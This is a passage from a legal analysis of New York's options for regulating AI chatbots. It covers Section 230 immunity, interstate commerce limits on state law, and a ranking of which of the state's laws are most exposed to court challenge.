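A small operator whose homework app runs on another company's model could argue that the model's developer is the "other" provider and claim immunity for itself. That might work if the app passed messages along unchanged. The argument would be weak if the operator had instructed the model to be the student's best friend, because the operator would then have helped to develop the reply.

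No court appears to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers a company's own chatbot. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss *Garcia*. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on other grounds in a defamation case in May 2025. KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025) reported that NetChoice argued the Arkansas law conflicted with the federal act, but that law concerned social media platforms.

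Congress may settle the matter first. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would repeal Section 230 entirely, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

Section 230 remains a serious obstacle when the complaint is about hosting. If Grok makes a sexualised image and a user posts it on X, the state can argue that Grok's owner created the image. But a claim that X should have deleted the post looks much more like the kind Section 230 forbids.

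### Can New York regulate companies elsewhere?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own businesses, directly control transactions wholly outside its borders, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. The executive order lists this as a ground on which the federal task force can challenge state AI laws, and alleges that some of those laws reach beyond state borders.

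A challenger could cite two older cases. In 1997 a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law against sending indecent material to minors online, because people posting on the internet could not stop New Yorkers from seeing their posts and so had to follow New York's rules everywhere. The federal appeals court for the region used similar reasoning against a Vermont law in 2003.

The minors' chatbot law is written to avoid this problem. It protects users who are in New York and applies to conduct occurring in the state, according to BillTrack50's summary of an early version of the bill. A Californian company would therefore not break the law if its chatbot flattered a teenager in Ohio. Companies can also estimate a user's location far better than they could in 1997, although they will get it wrong for some people who live near the border or use software that hides their location.

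The weakest of the four obstacles is the complaint that New York's rules would change what companies do in other states. A company may, for example, find it cheaper to give all American teenagers the New York version. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from farmers in other states, who had to change how they kept pigs to sell pork in California. A law is not invalid merely because it changes what businesses do elsewhere. A challenger would be left with the balancing test, under which New York can cite children's safety, and judges are reluctant to weigh that against engineering costs.

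### Which tools are most exposed?

The ranking runs from the safest tool to the most vulnerable, based on a judgement of legal risk rather than usefulness.

| Rank | Tool | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHIELD Act data-security cases | Very little, unless Congress passes a national data-security law |
| 2 | Deception and false advertising claims | A dispute over whether a slogan is factual; false commercial claims have no First Amendment protection |
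| 3 | Notices and crisis referrals in the 2025 companion law, and labels for AI-made performers | A compelled speech claim, which is weak against factual statements |
| 4 | Child Data Protection Act | Federal law overrides inconsistent state rules on data from children under 13 |
| 5 | Unfair and abusive practice claims about conversations | A First Amendment defence if the state attacks the words and not the design |
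| 6 | Minors' chatbot law: self-harm and sexual content | A challenge to the broadest wording; the core is fairly safe |
| 7 | RAISE Act | Preemption by Congress |
| 8 | Minors' chatbot law: age checks for non-sexual features | The disagreement among courts since *Paxton* |
| 9 | Minors' chatbot law: flattery and personal opinions | Strict scrutiny and vagueness |

The RAISE Act is the hardest to rank because the main threat to it is a bill that has not passed. It would fall to last place if Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and it could rise several places under Trahan's version.

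The unit can reduce its risk by bringing claims under more than one law. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers and the chatbot then flattered them into keeping secrets, the deception claim would survive even if a judge struck down the flattery ban. The judge could also leave the restrictions on the other eleven features in force if the legislature would have wanted them to stand without that ban.
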